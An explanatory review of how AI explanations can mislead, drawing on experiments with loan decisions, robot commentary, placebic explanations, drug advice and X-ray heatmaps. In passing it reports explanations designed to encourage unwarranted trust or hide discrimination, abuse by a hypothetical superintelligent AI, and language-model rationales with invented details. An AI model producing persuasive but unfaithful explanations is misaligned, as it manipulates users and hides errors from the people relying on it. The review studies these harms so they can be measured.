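# Side effects of AI explanations, and how to test for them before deployment

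## What is an AI explanation, and what counts as a side effect?

An AI explanation is any information given with an AI system's answer as a reason for it, or as an account of how the system reached it. MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, already had a large explanation component. Interest revived as hospitals, banks and courts began using models too complex for anyone to inspect directly, and research on making such models understandable is now called explainable AI, or XAI. Developers add explanations so that people can understand an answer and check it. Explanations can have other effects too. A reader may accept a wrong answer because the reason for it sounds right, and an outsider may learn something private from the explanation.

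### Five ways to explain a refused loan

Suppose an applicant who earns $2,800 a month asks a bank for a loan. The bank's model returns "refuse", and a loan officer must decide whether to follow it. The bank could attach several kinds of explanation to that answer.

Feature attribution scores or highlights the parts of the input that most influenced the answer. One common method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Suppose the model gives the average applicant a 60% chance of repaying. With only this applicant's income filled in, the figure drops to 45%; with only the time in the current job, to 55%; with both, to 35%. Income lowers the figure by 15 points if it is filled in first and 20 if second, or 17.5 on average. Time in the job lowers it by 5 or 10 points, or 7.5 on average, and the two scores add up to the full drop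 of 25 points. The officer sees a long bar for income and a short one for time in the job. On images, the same idea produces a heatmap, which leaves the viewer more to guess. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, describe a heatmap that highlights a young person's teeth to explain the label "young adult". Either the whiteness of the teeth or the smile could have mattered.

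The bank could instead show similar examples, meaning past applicants with files like this one and how their loans turned out. Or it could give a counterfactual, a change to the input that would have changed the answer. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives one that fits this applicant: the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been above $3,000.

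A rationale is an argument for the answer, written by a person or a language model. An example is that the applicant's income is low for a loan of this size and they changed jobs recently. If the bank uses a language model to read applications, there may also be a reasoning trace, which is the text the model produces before its final answer. Some products show users the whole trace, and others show a summary.

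### Faithful or convincing, trust or reliance

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the AI's answer. This is different from being convincing. Martens and colleagues describe an explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model doesn't use it; a loan officer could find this sensible. A correct SHAP chart, however, may mean nothing to the customer who receives it. A faithful explanation can also be selective. A bank could truthfully tell a woman that a higher income, a longer job tenure and a smaller loan would together have led to approval, but not tell her that she would also have been approved if she were a man.

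Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, argue that an explanation succeeds only if the prediction is accurate, the account of it is faithful and meets the user's needs, and the user understands that account and can use it. They warn that users may accept an explanation without noticing that the prediction or the account has failed. We therefore cannot judge whether an explanation is true by how persuasive users find it.

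Trust is also different from reliance. Trust is a person's belief about how reliable the AI is, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the person follows the AI's answer. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, make the same distinction between attitude and action, and separate both from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. Over-trust means believing the AI to be more reliable than it is. Over-reliance means following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. The research that Peters and Visser review is mixed on whether explanations raise trust, as many developers assume they do. Some studies find a positive relation, some a negative one, and some none. A fall in trust is not necessarily a failure, because an explanation can expose a fault that nobody had noticed, in which case the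 user should trust the system less.

For *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built a tool that suggests changes to a hospital ward's shift plan and gives a brief reason for each, such as a reduction in overstaffing. Nurses and shift planners generally liked the reasons, but the reasons did not significantly change how often they accepted the advice or how confident they were in their decisions. This null result is weak evidence that the reasons made no difference at all, but favourable questionnaire answers would have been a poor guide to what these planners did.

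### What explanations are for

Martens and colleagues list five purposes for an AI explanation. It can win acceptance for a system, justify a single decision to the person it concerns, expose faulty reasoning in time to correct it, help developers improve the model, or teach everyone involved something over time. Different people have different purposes. In the loan case, the bank's managers may care most about acceptance, while a data scientist wants a more accurate model and a regulator wants to know whether the offers are fair.

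Applicants have their own reasons for wanting an explanation. Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study of public attitudes to automated decisions, wanted explanations so they could spot errors, such as incorrect data behind a poor credit score, and prepare an appeal. Some also saw an explanation as a mark of respect. Applicants' aims can conflict with the managers', because an explanation that persuades everyone to accept a refusal helps the managers but not an applicant whose income the bank has recorded wrongly.

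Because explanations serve such different purposes, "side effect" needs a fixed reference point, and understanding is the most useful one. A side effect is any effect of an explanation other than the understanding it was meant to convey, whether good or bad, foreseen or not. A rise in trust is therefore a side effect even when the bank hoped for it.

The effect must also come from the explanation, not the answer. An officer who sees the word "refuse" may turn the applicant down because of that word alone. To find out what the explanation added, researchers need an answer-only condition, in which a group of people sees the same answer without any explanation.

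An older experiment with such a baseline, *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), found a side effect on people in the applicant's position. Feature attributions led people to think they knew enough to change the outcome, but when this ability was tested, their scores were almost the same as with no explanation. This could happen with the loan because a long bar beside "income" looks like advice to earn more but doesn't show how much more would be enough. Counterfactuals did improve people's ability to change the outcome, but they also seemed to fix attention on the factors people could alter, and so weakened their ability to generalise.

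### Pitfalls and dark patterns

In *Explainability pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) use the term "explainability pitfall" for a harmful effect of an explanation that arises without any intent to manipulate the user. They contrast it with a dark pattern, a term from interface design for a feature built to trick people. They count perverse incentives, such as putting growth ahead of responsible care, as a source of dark patterns, which makes the distinction hard to apply in any company that judges its explanations by how many customers they win. A pitfall also becomes a dark pattern once someone notices it and uses it deliberately. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) describes a possible example, not a documented case, in which a firm with psychological data about its users could design explanations that encourage unwarranted trust.

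The designer's motive makes no difference to the loan officer who approves a bad loan, and the same experiment would detect the harm whatever the motive. Motive matters more for blame, and probably for whether the company wants to run the experiment. Ehsan and Riedl do not accept good intentions as an excuse. They also hold that pitfalls become visible only after people use an explanation, so technical checks on the explanation alone would miss them.

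Their main example is an experiment with robots in *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024). The participants were 96 students from a university AI course and 83 people with no AI or programming knowledge. They imagined that they were explorers trapped on another planet who depended on a robot to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots that took identical actions, sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing, and differed only in their running commentary. One robot gave reasons in ordinary language, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed only numbers.

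Those numbers were Q-values. All three robots used Q-learning, in which Q(s, a) estimates how much future reward action *a* will bring in situation *s*. The robot takes the action with the highest value. The display was faithful in a narrow sense, because it showed the values that determined each move. But the researchers did not tell participants what the numbers were or which action each belonged to. Even with labels, Q-values would show how the robot ranked the actions but not why it ranked them that way.

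Participants then ranked the robots on five questions, including how understandable and how intelligent each was, and explained their rankings in writing. The students found the numbers robot less understandable than the announcing robot but more intelligent (p = 0.011). They ranked the robot that gave reasons above both. The people without AI training preferred the announcing robot to the numbers robot on every question except intelligence, where they showed no detectable preference among the three robots.

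The written answers suggest that students and untrained participants respected the numbers for different reasons. Students took the mathematics as a sign that an algorithm was at work, and many expected to use it later to debug the robot, although the cause of a failure could not have been found from Q-values. Some untrained participants thought that output so hard to understand must come from a higher intelligence.

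Ehsan and Riedl describe this as misplaced faith in numbers by both groups. The rankings support that only for the students, and only in comparison with the robot that announced its moves. For the other group, the evidence is a set of comments and the lack of a preference that the group showed on the other four questions. The experiment measured perceptions and gave participants no decisions to make, so it is evidence about trust, not reliance. It does show how much a faithful explanation can differ from a convincing one. Participants understood the Q-values least, and the reasons they liked best came from a separate text generator that the researchers had built to produce plausible rationales.

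Background also seems to matter outside the lava-field experiment. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a study of explanations written by a language model, found that frequent AI users gained somewhat more self-reported trust from the explanations than infrequent users. The pattern was reversed for the study's other measure of experience, prior use of explanation tools.

### Mapping the possible harms

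In *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, Anik and Bunt (2026) conducted a scoping review, a survey that maps what a body of research covers, to find pitfalls of this kind. They sorted the pitfalls into two groups. Effects on users include trust that doesn't match the system's reliability, over-reliance, high mental load, misinterpretation, and frustration. Problems with explanation design include distracting interfaces, formats that encourage passive reading, too much or overly complex information, ambiguity, and nothing the reader can act on.

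Some of the groups are causes and others are outcomes. For example, a loan officer who faces a hundred bars (a design problem) may feel overloaded and follow the model anyway (an effect). Anik and Bunt searched for phrases such as "harms of AI explanations", so their review covers the harms that researchers have described but does not measure how common they are. Users' preferences are also not enough to rule out side effects. In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) found that people in their experiment preferred detailed explanations, although these took more mental effort.

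*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2024), a manifesto by Longo and colleagues, sorts 28 open problems of explainable AI (27 in the preprint) into nine categories. The preprint's eighth category, "Mitigating the Negative Impact of XAI", contains four problems. One is failed support, where a poor explanation can make people reject correct advice or a persuasive one can make them accept wrong advice. Another is the lack of criteria for showing that an explanation is false. The other two are abuse by malicious people and abuse by a hypothetical superintelligent AI. The manifesto's example of human abuse is an employer who discriminates against job applicants and gives borderline plausible explanations to avoid detection.

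That employer's victims are not users of the system. Martens and colleagues go further, listing seven possible harms that include wrong decisions, unfair treatment, privacy breaches, leaked trade secrets and money wasted on explanations that nobody wants. They illustrate these mostly with invented cases. The table below therefore lists possible side effects to look for, using the loan as the example, and some entries have much more evidence behind them than others.

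| Who is affected | Possible harm | Possible benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The user (the loan officer) | Follows a wrong answer because the reason fits prior beliefs; rejects a right answer because the reason is unclear; spends more mental effort | Learns over time about lending and about the model's weaknesses |
| The person decided about (the applicant) | Suffers discrimination behind carefully chosen reasons; wrongly believes that they know how to get approval (*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*) | Finds incorrect data and prepares an appeal (*A cold, technical decision-maker*) |
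| The people in the training data (past borrowers) | An outsider works out who they are, or that the bank used their records (Martens and colleagues) | Can discover that the model draws on their data and ask for its removal (Longo and colleagues) |
| The system's owner (the bank) | Reveals its approval thresholds to rivals or fraudsters; sees staff ignore a useful model; pays for unwanted explanations (Martens and colleagues) | Gains wider adoption; finds faults in the model |

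## Why might an explanation make a wrong answer convincing?

A perfectly rational loan officer who had the applicant's whole file and the model's answer would neither gain nor lose from an explanation. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove this in *Explanations are a Means to an End* for any explanation that follows from the file and the answer by a fixed rule. Real officers may still change their minds after reading such an explanation. Since it adds no information, the change must come from how people handle the information they already have.

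### An ideal reasoner and a refused loan

Guo and colleagues score each decision against the truth, which here is whether the applicant would repay. Their ideal reasoner knows how often each outcome goes with each kind of case, uses Bayes' rule to revise its probabilities given the evidence, and takes the action with the highest expected score.

Suppose applicants differ only in income and time in the job, and the four combinations are equally common. A decision is right if the officer approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not. The model lowers an applicant's score for a low income and for a short time in the job, but only a low income lowers it enough for a refusal. Its explanation lists whatever lowered the score.

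| Income, time in job | Chance of repaying | Model's answer | Explanation | Ideal officer's decision | Chance that decision is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, long | 90% | Approve | Nothing lowered the score | Approve | 90% |
| High, short | 70% | Approve | Short time in job | Approve | 70% |
| Low, long | 60% | Refuse | Low income | Approve | 60% |
| Low, short | 30% | Refuse | Low income, short time in job | Refuse | 70% |

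The ideal officer is right 72.5% of the time on average, and the explanation cannot raise that figure. Every applicant with a low income and a long time in the job gets the same explanation, so the chance of repayment is still 60% after the officer reads it, and the officer still overrules the model.

A real officer who would have approved those applicants from the file alone might read "low income" in the explanation, find it a sound reason, and refuse them. That officer would then be right about only 40% of them, and overall accuracy would fall to 67.5%, even though the explanation is faithful and adds no information to the file.

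Let X be the features of the case, Ŷ the model's answer, Z the explanation, and R the best expected score anyone can reach with the information in brackets. Guo and colleagues show that R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ). Someone who has X and Ŷ can work out Z, because Z follows from them by a fixed rule, and someone who has all three can ignore Z. The statistician David Blackwell proved that anyone who can reproduce a signal from what they already have can do at least as well as someone who receives it. Each of these two people can therefore do at least as well as the other, so their best scores are equal. By the same argument, an ideal officer who has everything the model read doesn't need the model's answer either.

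### When an explanation brings news

The result fails if the user lacks some of the features. Suppose the officer's screen shows only "approve" or "refuse". On average, 45% of the refused applicants would repay, so an ideal officer follows every refusal and is right 67.5% of the time. When the explanation is added, the officer can infer from "low income" alone that the applicant has been in the job a long time. The officer now approves that group and is right 72.5% of the time, a gain of five points that comes from real information.

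It also fails if a rationale includes evidence from outside the file. A language model with web access might write that the applicant's employer is about to close. No rule could produce that sentence from the file and the answer, so even an ideal officer could learn from it.

The ideal officer also has knowledge that few real officers have, such as the 60% in the third row. A real officer could learn from similar past cases how loans of this kind turn out, which the ideal officer already knows. Guo and colleagues consider someone at the other extreme, who has no idea how cases, answers and outcomes are related. That person has no grounds for judging the answer or the explanation, and can benefit only if the explanation includes direct information about the outcome, such as the chance that the answer is correct.

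An officer who has met the applicant may have private knowledge that the model lacks, but the explanation is still redundant for an ideal officer with that knowledge. Researchers can't see what the officer knows, so Guo and colleagues suggest giving the ideal reasoner people's unaided decisions along with the recorded features. If the reasoner's score goes up, the people knew something that wasn't in the data.

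### What limited readers do with an explanation

Guo and colleagues describe two ways in which an explanation can help people whose decisions fall short of the ideal. Some people take in the details of a case imprecisely, like an officer who skims a long file. A chart that points to income may make the relevant evidence easier for them to use. Others know the odds but choose erratically. They can use the explanation to judge whether the model is right, for instance by checking whether it highlights the features they would have picked.

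This check can also go wrong, because an explanation that matches the reader's beliefs is evidence for the answer only if those beliefs are sound. A loan officer who already thinks low income is the main danger will see "low income" in the explanation and conclude that the model is reasoning well, even in the group where most applicants would repay.

Explanations should then help more when people miss more on their own. Guo and colleagues re-analysed two earlier experiments that fit this pattern. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and their unaided judgments captured only about a fifth of the attainable gain over guessing. Three kinds of explanation each raised accuracy, by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. Most of the explanations added almost no useful information to what people had already picked up,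 and the effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1.

None of this explains why a reader would move towards a wrong answer in particular. One possibility is that checking takes more effort than it seems to be worth. Two others concern what people infer from the explanation.

### The presence of an explanation as a sign of competence

People may assume that a system knows what it is doing simply because it gives reasons. If so, they should accept answers about as often with a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no relevant information, as with a real one. A placebo explanation should also increase acceptance of wrong answers as much as right ones.

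The idea goes back to an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues. A researcher asked to go ahead of people in line at a library copying machine. When the favour was small, 60% agreed to a request with no reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when given the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tried the same thing with a mock nutrition app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people with IT backgrounds planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw placebos, such as a request for age and weight "because the algorithm takes them into account". Two of the ten people without explanations agreed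 that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who saw placebos and all ten who saw real explanations. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did.

Fisher's exact test, which suits samples this small, gives p ≈ 0.09 for the difference between none and four out of ten. The placebo also had some content, because it told people that they would "reach the best result" with the recommended meal. The group without explanations got no such promise, and the four people in the placebo group who chose salad said that they wanted the best result for the mother, so the promise alone could account for their choice. The salad was also an unwelcome answer rather than a wrong one, so the experiment is evidence about compliance, not over-reliance.

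A later experiment did include wrong answers, and people did not follow them more often when they came with explanations. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023), 80 people guessed whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then saw predictions from a supposed AI that was right only half the time. For 40 of them, each prediction came with a rationale that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. When the AI contradicted a correct first guess, people switched to its wrong answer 9% of the time without a rationale and 7% of the time with one. Ten people without rationales switched at least once, compared with seven who had them.

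Stated trust was slightly higher in the group with rationales, although only 31 people completed that questionnaire. None of the differences in switching or in views of the AI was significant. The experiment also had little chance of detecting an effect, because hardly anyone changed their guess. Spillner and colleagues did find a worrying lack of scrutiny. Participants knew that the AI had only the lyrics, the artist's name and the country, but nobody remarked that some rationales praised the singer's delivery or the tempo.

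The best behavioural evidence for the competence account may be the random-highlight condition in the fake-review experiment. Highlighting ten random words raised people's accuracy by 7 points (95% interval 3 to 10), while highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised it by 10 (7 to 13). Random words can't help anyone recognise a fake, so the highlights probably raised accuracy by making people follow the model more often. Spillner and colleagues note that the model in that experiment was more accurate than the people. On a task where the model was less accurate than they were, following it more often would have lowered their accuracy.

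The content of an explanation can matter as well as its presence. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), participants used an image classifier, and those who saw explanations that made little sense to a human underestimated its accuracy. People can often see for themselves whether a highlighted patch covers the right object. Content may matter less in tasks where users have no such check, and *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) raises particular concern about misleading explanations in those tasks.

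The nurse-scheduling study, where reasons did not significantly change acceptance, also fits the competence account poorly. Eye-tracking showed that the planners spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the shift plan. Rollwagen and colleagues compare the planners' response to the placebo effect, but a placebo effect should have raised their trust scores too, and these did not rise significantly. An empty explanation can probably raise stated trust, but the evidence that it makes people accept wrong answers is weak.

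### Fluent wording as a sign of accuracy

Readers may also infer that an answer is right because its explanation reads well. This is reasonable with people, who tend to hesitate and hedge when they are unsure, but a language model can write smoothly whether it is right or wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), summarising earlier experiments, says that readers of long written explanations tend to believe what sounds plausible without looking closely at its accuracy or logic. If so, a polished explanation should persuade more than a clumsy one with the same content, and a placebo explanation should persuade only if it is well written.

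Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) express the idea as a formula in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*. In their experiment, medical students divided 100 percentage points among five possible drugs for a patient, saw advice from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. The advice was right in 73% of cases.

The formula is easiest to follow in odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. Suppose an AI has accuracy μ and, when wrong, is equally likely to name any of the other four drugs. Its advice should then multiply a student's odds on the recommended drug by 4μ/(1 − μ), which is about 10.8 for a 73% accurate AI. Khanna and colleagues add a weight for the explanation:

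new odds = old odds × 4μ/(1 − μ) × exp(λq)

Here q is the quality the student sees in the explanation, from 0 to 1, and λ is how easily explanations sway that student. If either is zero, the weight is 1 and the explanation has no effect.

The weight's effect depends on where it enters the calculation. Khanna and colleagues first define it as a factor in how likely the evidence would be under each possible answer. That factor is the same for all five answers, so it would cancel out. In their formula for the student's final belief, however, the factor applies only to the recommended drug, so it multiplies that drug's odds.

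They also run the calculation backwards. From a student's percentages before and after the advice, they work out how accurate an ideal reasoner would have to think the AI was to make the same move. They call this the implied accuracy. A student who goes from 30% to 85% on the recommended drug is treating the AI as about 77% accurate. (The paper gives 85% for this example, which doesn't match its own formula.)

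When the advice was right and came with an explanation, the implied accuracy averaged 88.2%, which corresponds to odds of being right of 0.882/0.118 = 7.5. The AI's true accuracy of 73% corresponds to odds of 0.73/0.27 = 2.7. Measured in odds, the students therefore gave the advice about 2.8 times the weight that its true accuracy warranted.

The explanation accounts for only part of this effect. Students who saw correct advice without an explanation already treated the AI as 83.9% accurate, which corresponds to odds of 5.2. The explanation multiplies those odds by 7.5/5.2, or about 1.4. A student who starts at 30% should ideally move to 82% when the AI is 73% accurate. The answer alone moves the student to 90%, and the explanation adds about 3 points.

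Even the excess without an explanation may not be a mistake. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy only as above 70%, so a student who assumed 80% was not contradicting them. A student might also see the right drug named, remember why it is right, and move further than their first percentages would justify.

### Do wrong answers persuade as well as right ones?

Khanna and colleagues assume that explanations are, on average, equally good for right and wrong advice. They did not measure quality, so the assumption has only indirect support. With explanations, implied accuracy was 79.2% for wrong advice and 88.2% for right advice, but most of that gap was also there without explanations, so it is not strong evidence against the assumption. The table compares results with and without explanations and gives the factor by which the explanation multiplied the odds. The factors are approximate because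 they come from group averages.

| Advice from the AI | Implied accuracy, answer only | Implied accuracy, with explanation | Explanation's factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, both formats | 83.9% | 88.2% | 1.4 |
| Wrong, both formats | 75.8% | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| Right, one drug named | 90.2% | 94.5% | 1.9 |
| Wrong, one drug named | 80.0% | 78.6% | 0.9 |
| Right, two drugs with percentages | 77.7% | 81.9% | 1.3 |
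| Wrong, two drugs with percentages | 71.7% | 79.7% | 1.5 |

When the two formats are combined, explanations swayed students about equally whether the advice was right or wrong, as the assumption predicts. But when the AI named one drug, explanations made right advice more persuasive and had no measurable effect on wrong advice. When it named two drugs with percentages, such as 70% and 30%, explanations made wrong advice more persuasive by at least as much as right advice. A single weight that ignores correctness can't produce both patterns.

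The difference between formats for wrong advice might be due to chance, since it reaches only the 10% significance level. With one drug named, the standard errors for wrong advice are consistent with anything from a fall of about 8 points in implied accuracy to a rise of about 5. The formula also fits the percentage format poorly, because it treats the four other drugs as equally likely, while this advice singled out one of them as the second choice.

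*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) offers independent evidence from an experiment on AI advice that draws on more than one kind of input. Explanations raised the share of people who followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, multiplying the odds by 1.26. The share who overrode wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, which multiplied the odds of failing to override it by 1.10, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.45. That interval includes both no effect and the 1.26 found for right advice, so the result is compatible with explanations making right and wrong advice equally more persuasive, but doesn't establish it. The paper also warns against reading the result as proof that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

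The theoretical argument for equal persuasion also has a gap. Khanna and colleagues reason that a language model writes its explanation from its input, without access to the truth, so the explanation's quality can't depend on whether the answer is right. But quality could depend on how hard the case is. Suppose half the cases are easy, and in those the AI is right 90% of the time and its explanations have a quality of 0.8. In the hard half, it is right 50% of the time and the quality is 0.6. The average quality is then 0.73 for right answers and 0.63 for wrong ones, even though the AI has no access to the truth. The size of this difference depends on the model and the task. Developers can measure it by having people rate explanations for right and wrong answers without being told which answers are right.

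The experiment also can't show that fluency persuaded the students, because it compared an explanation with no explanation. The competence account and ordinary learning both predict a similar effect. For example, one explanation listed recommended limits for cholesterol and triglycerides that were not in the patient's description, and a student who didn't know those limits had some reason to change their mind. To isolate fluency, researchers would need to attach two explanations with the same facts to the same wrong answer, one written well and one badly.

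## Do explanations make people accept more wrong answers?

Explanations make people accept more wrong answers in some experiments and make no detectable difference in others. The effect is easy to overstate, because wrong answers mislead people even without an explanation.

### The harm a wrong answer does by itself

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how people respond to an AI that is nearly always wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in a cartoon, and could always decline to answer. Some had no AI, and the others had access to answers from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model chosen because it got almost all of these questions wrong. Newer models got most of them right, so the results don't show how often AI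 errs. In every experiment after the first, the AI's answers came from a stored set of three per question.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions and people with AI declined 6%. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also counted correct answers. When no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% right and people with AI got 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

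The people with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so the AI's answers must have replaced some correct ones. Many people seem to have copied the AI's answers. Two of the 18 stored answers could pass under the researchers' marking scheme. One described the turtle as green, and the other described a football team's shirts as white but with the wrong trim. Someone who copied every stored answer would therefore get at most 11% right, which is close to what people with AI scored.

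It helped a little to pay people ten cents for each right answer and take away ten cents for each wrong one. Under those terms, people with AI got 14% to 17% right, compared with 27% to 33% for those without. People also did no better when they got the AI's advice without asking for it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it would on a loan officer's screen. With no money at stake, people with AI got 7% right, compared with 27% for those without.

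Most of these answers included a line or two of invented detail. One said that a character's car was a 2007 Fiat 500 and added that it reflected her "practical and resourceful nature". Some readers may have taken such details as reasons to believe the answer, so the loss of 18 percentage points does not cleanly measure the effect of an answer without an explanation. It still shows how large a loss researchers could wrongly blame on explanations if they left out the answer-only condition.

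An experiment with clinicians separates the two effects better. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. About half saw the AI's predictions alone, and the rest also saw heatmaps on the chest X-rays. Some predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to favour pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

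The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points when shown alone and by 9.1 points when shown with heatmaps. The difference of about 2 points in favour of the heatmaps could easily be chance (95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 better), so nearly all of the measurable harm came from the predictions. Jabbour and colleagues had hoped that the heatmaps would expose the bias, but found no clear sign of this. An unbiased model raised accuracy by 2.9 points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them.

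### When the AI is no better than its users

Before 2021, many experiments found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out a weakness in these results. In every experiment they examined, the AI alone was more accurate than people, with or without its help. In one experiment on fake reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Following the AI more often would therefore have raised people's accuracy.

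Bansal and colleagues therefore built three tasks on which the AI and an average person were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online and, after screening, kept about 100 in each group. In two of the tasks, people decided whether reviews were positive, with beer reviews in one and book reviews in the other. The third used logic questions from the admission test for American law schools. People earned a bonus for high accuracy. In the review tasks, the AI was right 84% of the time, which was too low to earn the bonus just by copying it.

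The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, a harder baseline to beat than the answer alone. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions. Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any task. With beer reviews, for example, people were right 89% of the time with the answer and confidence, and 88% when the interface also highlighted the words behind the AI's answer.

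This flat average hid opposite changes on beer reviews and logic questions, where explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on book reviews, the same kind of explanation made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easier to spot. Most people working alone were right about the reviews that the AI got wrong, and participants learned after each review whether their answer was correct. After seeing the AI make a few obvious mistakes, they may have stopped relying on it. People in the book task were also the most likely to say they had ignored the AI. But each review task contained only eight wrong AI answers, and the logic task only seven, so the difference between tasks could depend on a few unusual items.

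The study also tested showing reasons for the two leading answers, either every time or only when the AI's confidence was low. The selective version made people agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low. But people who doubt a wrong answer still have to find the right one, and overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

### Medical students and a mostly correct AI

The clearest evidence of harm from explanations comes from the drug-advice experiment by Khanna and colleagues. The researchers randomly assigned 257 medical students to see the advice with or without an explanation, and the students made 3,855 decisions in total. Accuracy here means the average number of points, out of 100, that a student gave to the right drug after seeing the advice, not the share of patients who would have received that drug.

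Explanations raised accuracy from 87.4 to 93.7 points when the AI was right, a gain of 6.3 (95% interval 4.9 to 7.7), and lowered it from 14.3 to 9.4 when the AI was wrong, a loss of 4.9 (1.8 to 8.0). Students who saw wrong advice without an explanation were already doing badly, partly because the AI tended to fail on questions that students also found hard. The published averages imply that the students' first choice was right in about 60% of the cases that the AI got right and about 30% of those it got wrong.

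Explanations of wrong advice lowered accuracy by 3.1 points (standard error 2.1) when the AI named one drug and by 6.6 points (standard error 2.4) when it named two with percentages. The difference between the two formats could be due to chance, and it is as uncertain as the difference in implied accuracy.

After wrong advice with an explanation, students also gave the right drug more points in absolute terms if they had seen percentages (11.6) than if they had seen a single drug (7.3). Even without an explanation, students who saw a single drug gave the right one only 10.4 points. One likely reason is that the second drug on the list was sometimes the right one.

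### How often must the AI be right for explanations to pay?

The AI was right in 73% of cases, so the average effect of an explanation was

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ +3.3 points.

By the same calculation, explanations help on average when 6.3p is greater than 4.9(1 − p), where p is the share of cases the AI gets right. That happens when p is above 4.9/(6.3 + 4.9), or about 44%. Almost any AI a hospital would consider using should be more accurate than that.

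The 44% break-even point is only a rough guide. It could be anywhere from 19% to 62% if we use the ends of the two 95% intervals instead of the central estimates. The calculation also assumes that the two effects would stay the same for a better or worse AI. The students knew that this AI was right more than 70% of the time, and they would presumably have paid less attention to one that was right only half the time.

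The break-even calculation also gives every point equal weight. A point lost when the AI is wrong may matter more than a point gained when it is right, for instance if the AI fails mostly on unusual patients for whom the wrong drug is dangerous. With an AI that is right 73% of the time, explanations do more harm than good once a lost point matters about 3.5 times as much as a gained one. If it matters ten times as much, the accuracy the AI needs to break even rises from 44% to 89%.

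The average also combines people who gain with people who lose. The table separates the cases by whether the student chose correctly before getting any advice.

| Student's first choice | AI's advice | Points on right drug, answer only | Points on right drug, with explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2 | 96.8 | +0.6 |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7 | 21.3 | −14.4 |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6 | 88.4 | +13.9 |
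| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9 | 3.6 | −1.3 |

When students had already chosen the right drug, explanations raised their results by only 0.6 points if the AI was right and lowered them by 14.4 points if it was wrong. To break even, the AI would have to be right in 14.4/(14.4 + 0.6), or 96%, of these cases. The published averages imply that it was right in about 84%, so explanations lowered these students' results by nearly 2 points on average. When the first choice was wrong, explanations raised results by about 8 points.

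A hospital can't use this split to decide who should see explanations, because nobody knows in advance whether a doctor's first choice is right. It could use measured skill instead. In an exploratory analysis, Khanna and colleagues picked out students who were more accurate than most but less confident. With explanations, this group gained 3.6 points when the AI was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong, for an average loss of 0.7 points. The average loss is well within the margin of error, so the group may have gained a little. The estimated loss on wrong advice is still large, and it fell on people whose own judgment would have been a useful check on the AI.

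The average gain also has the weakness that Bansal and colleagues found in older work. A student who always gave all 100 points to the AI's first choice would have averaged about 73. Explanations raised the average from 68.1 to 72.1 among students who saw one drug, and from 67.7 to 70.4 among those who saw percentages. Both groups moved towards the score they could have reached by copying the AI, so the higher averages are not evidence that the explanations helped students judge its advice.

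### Written rationales outside medicine

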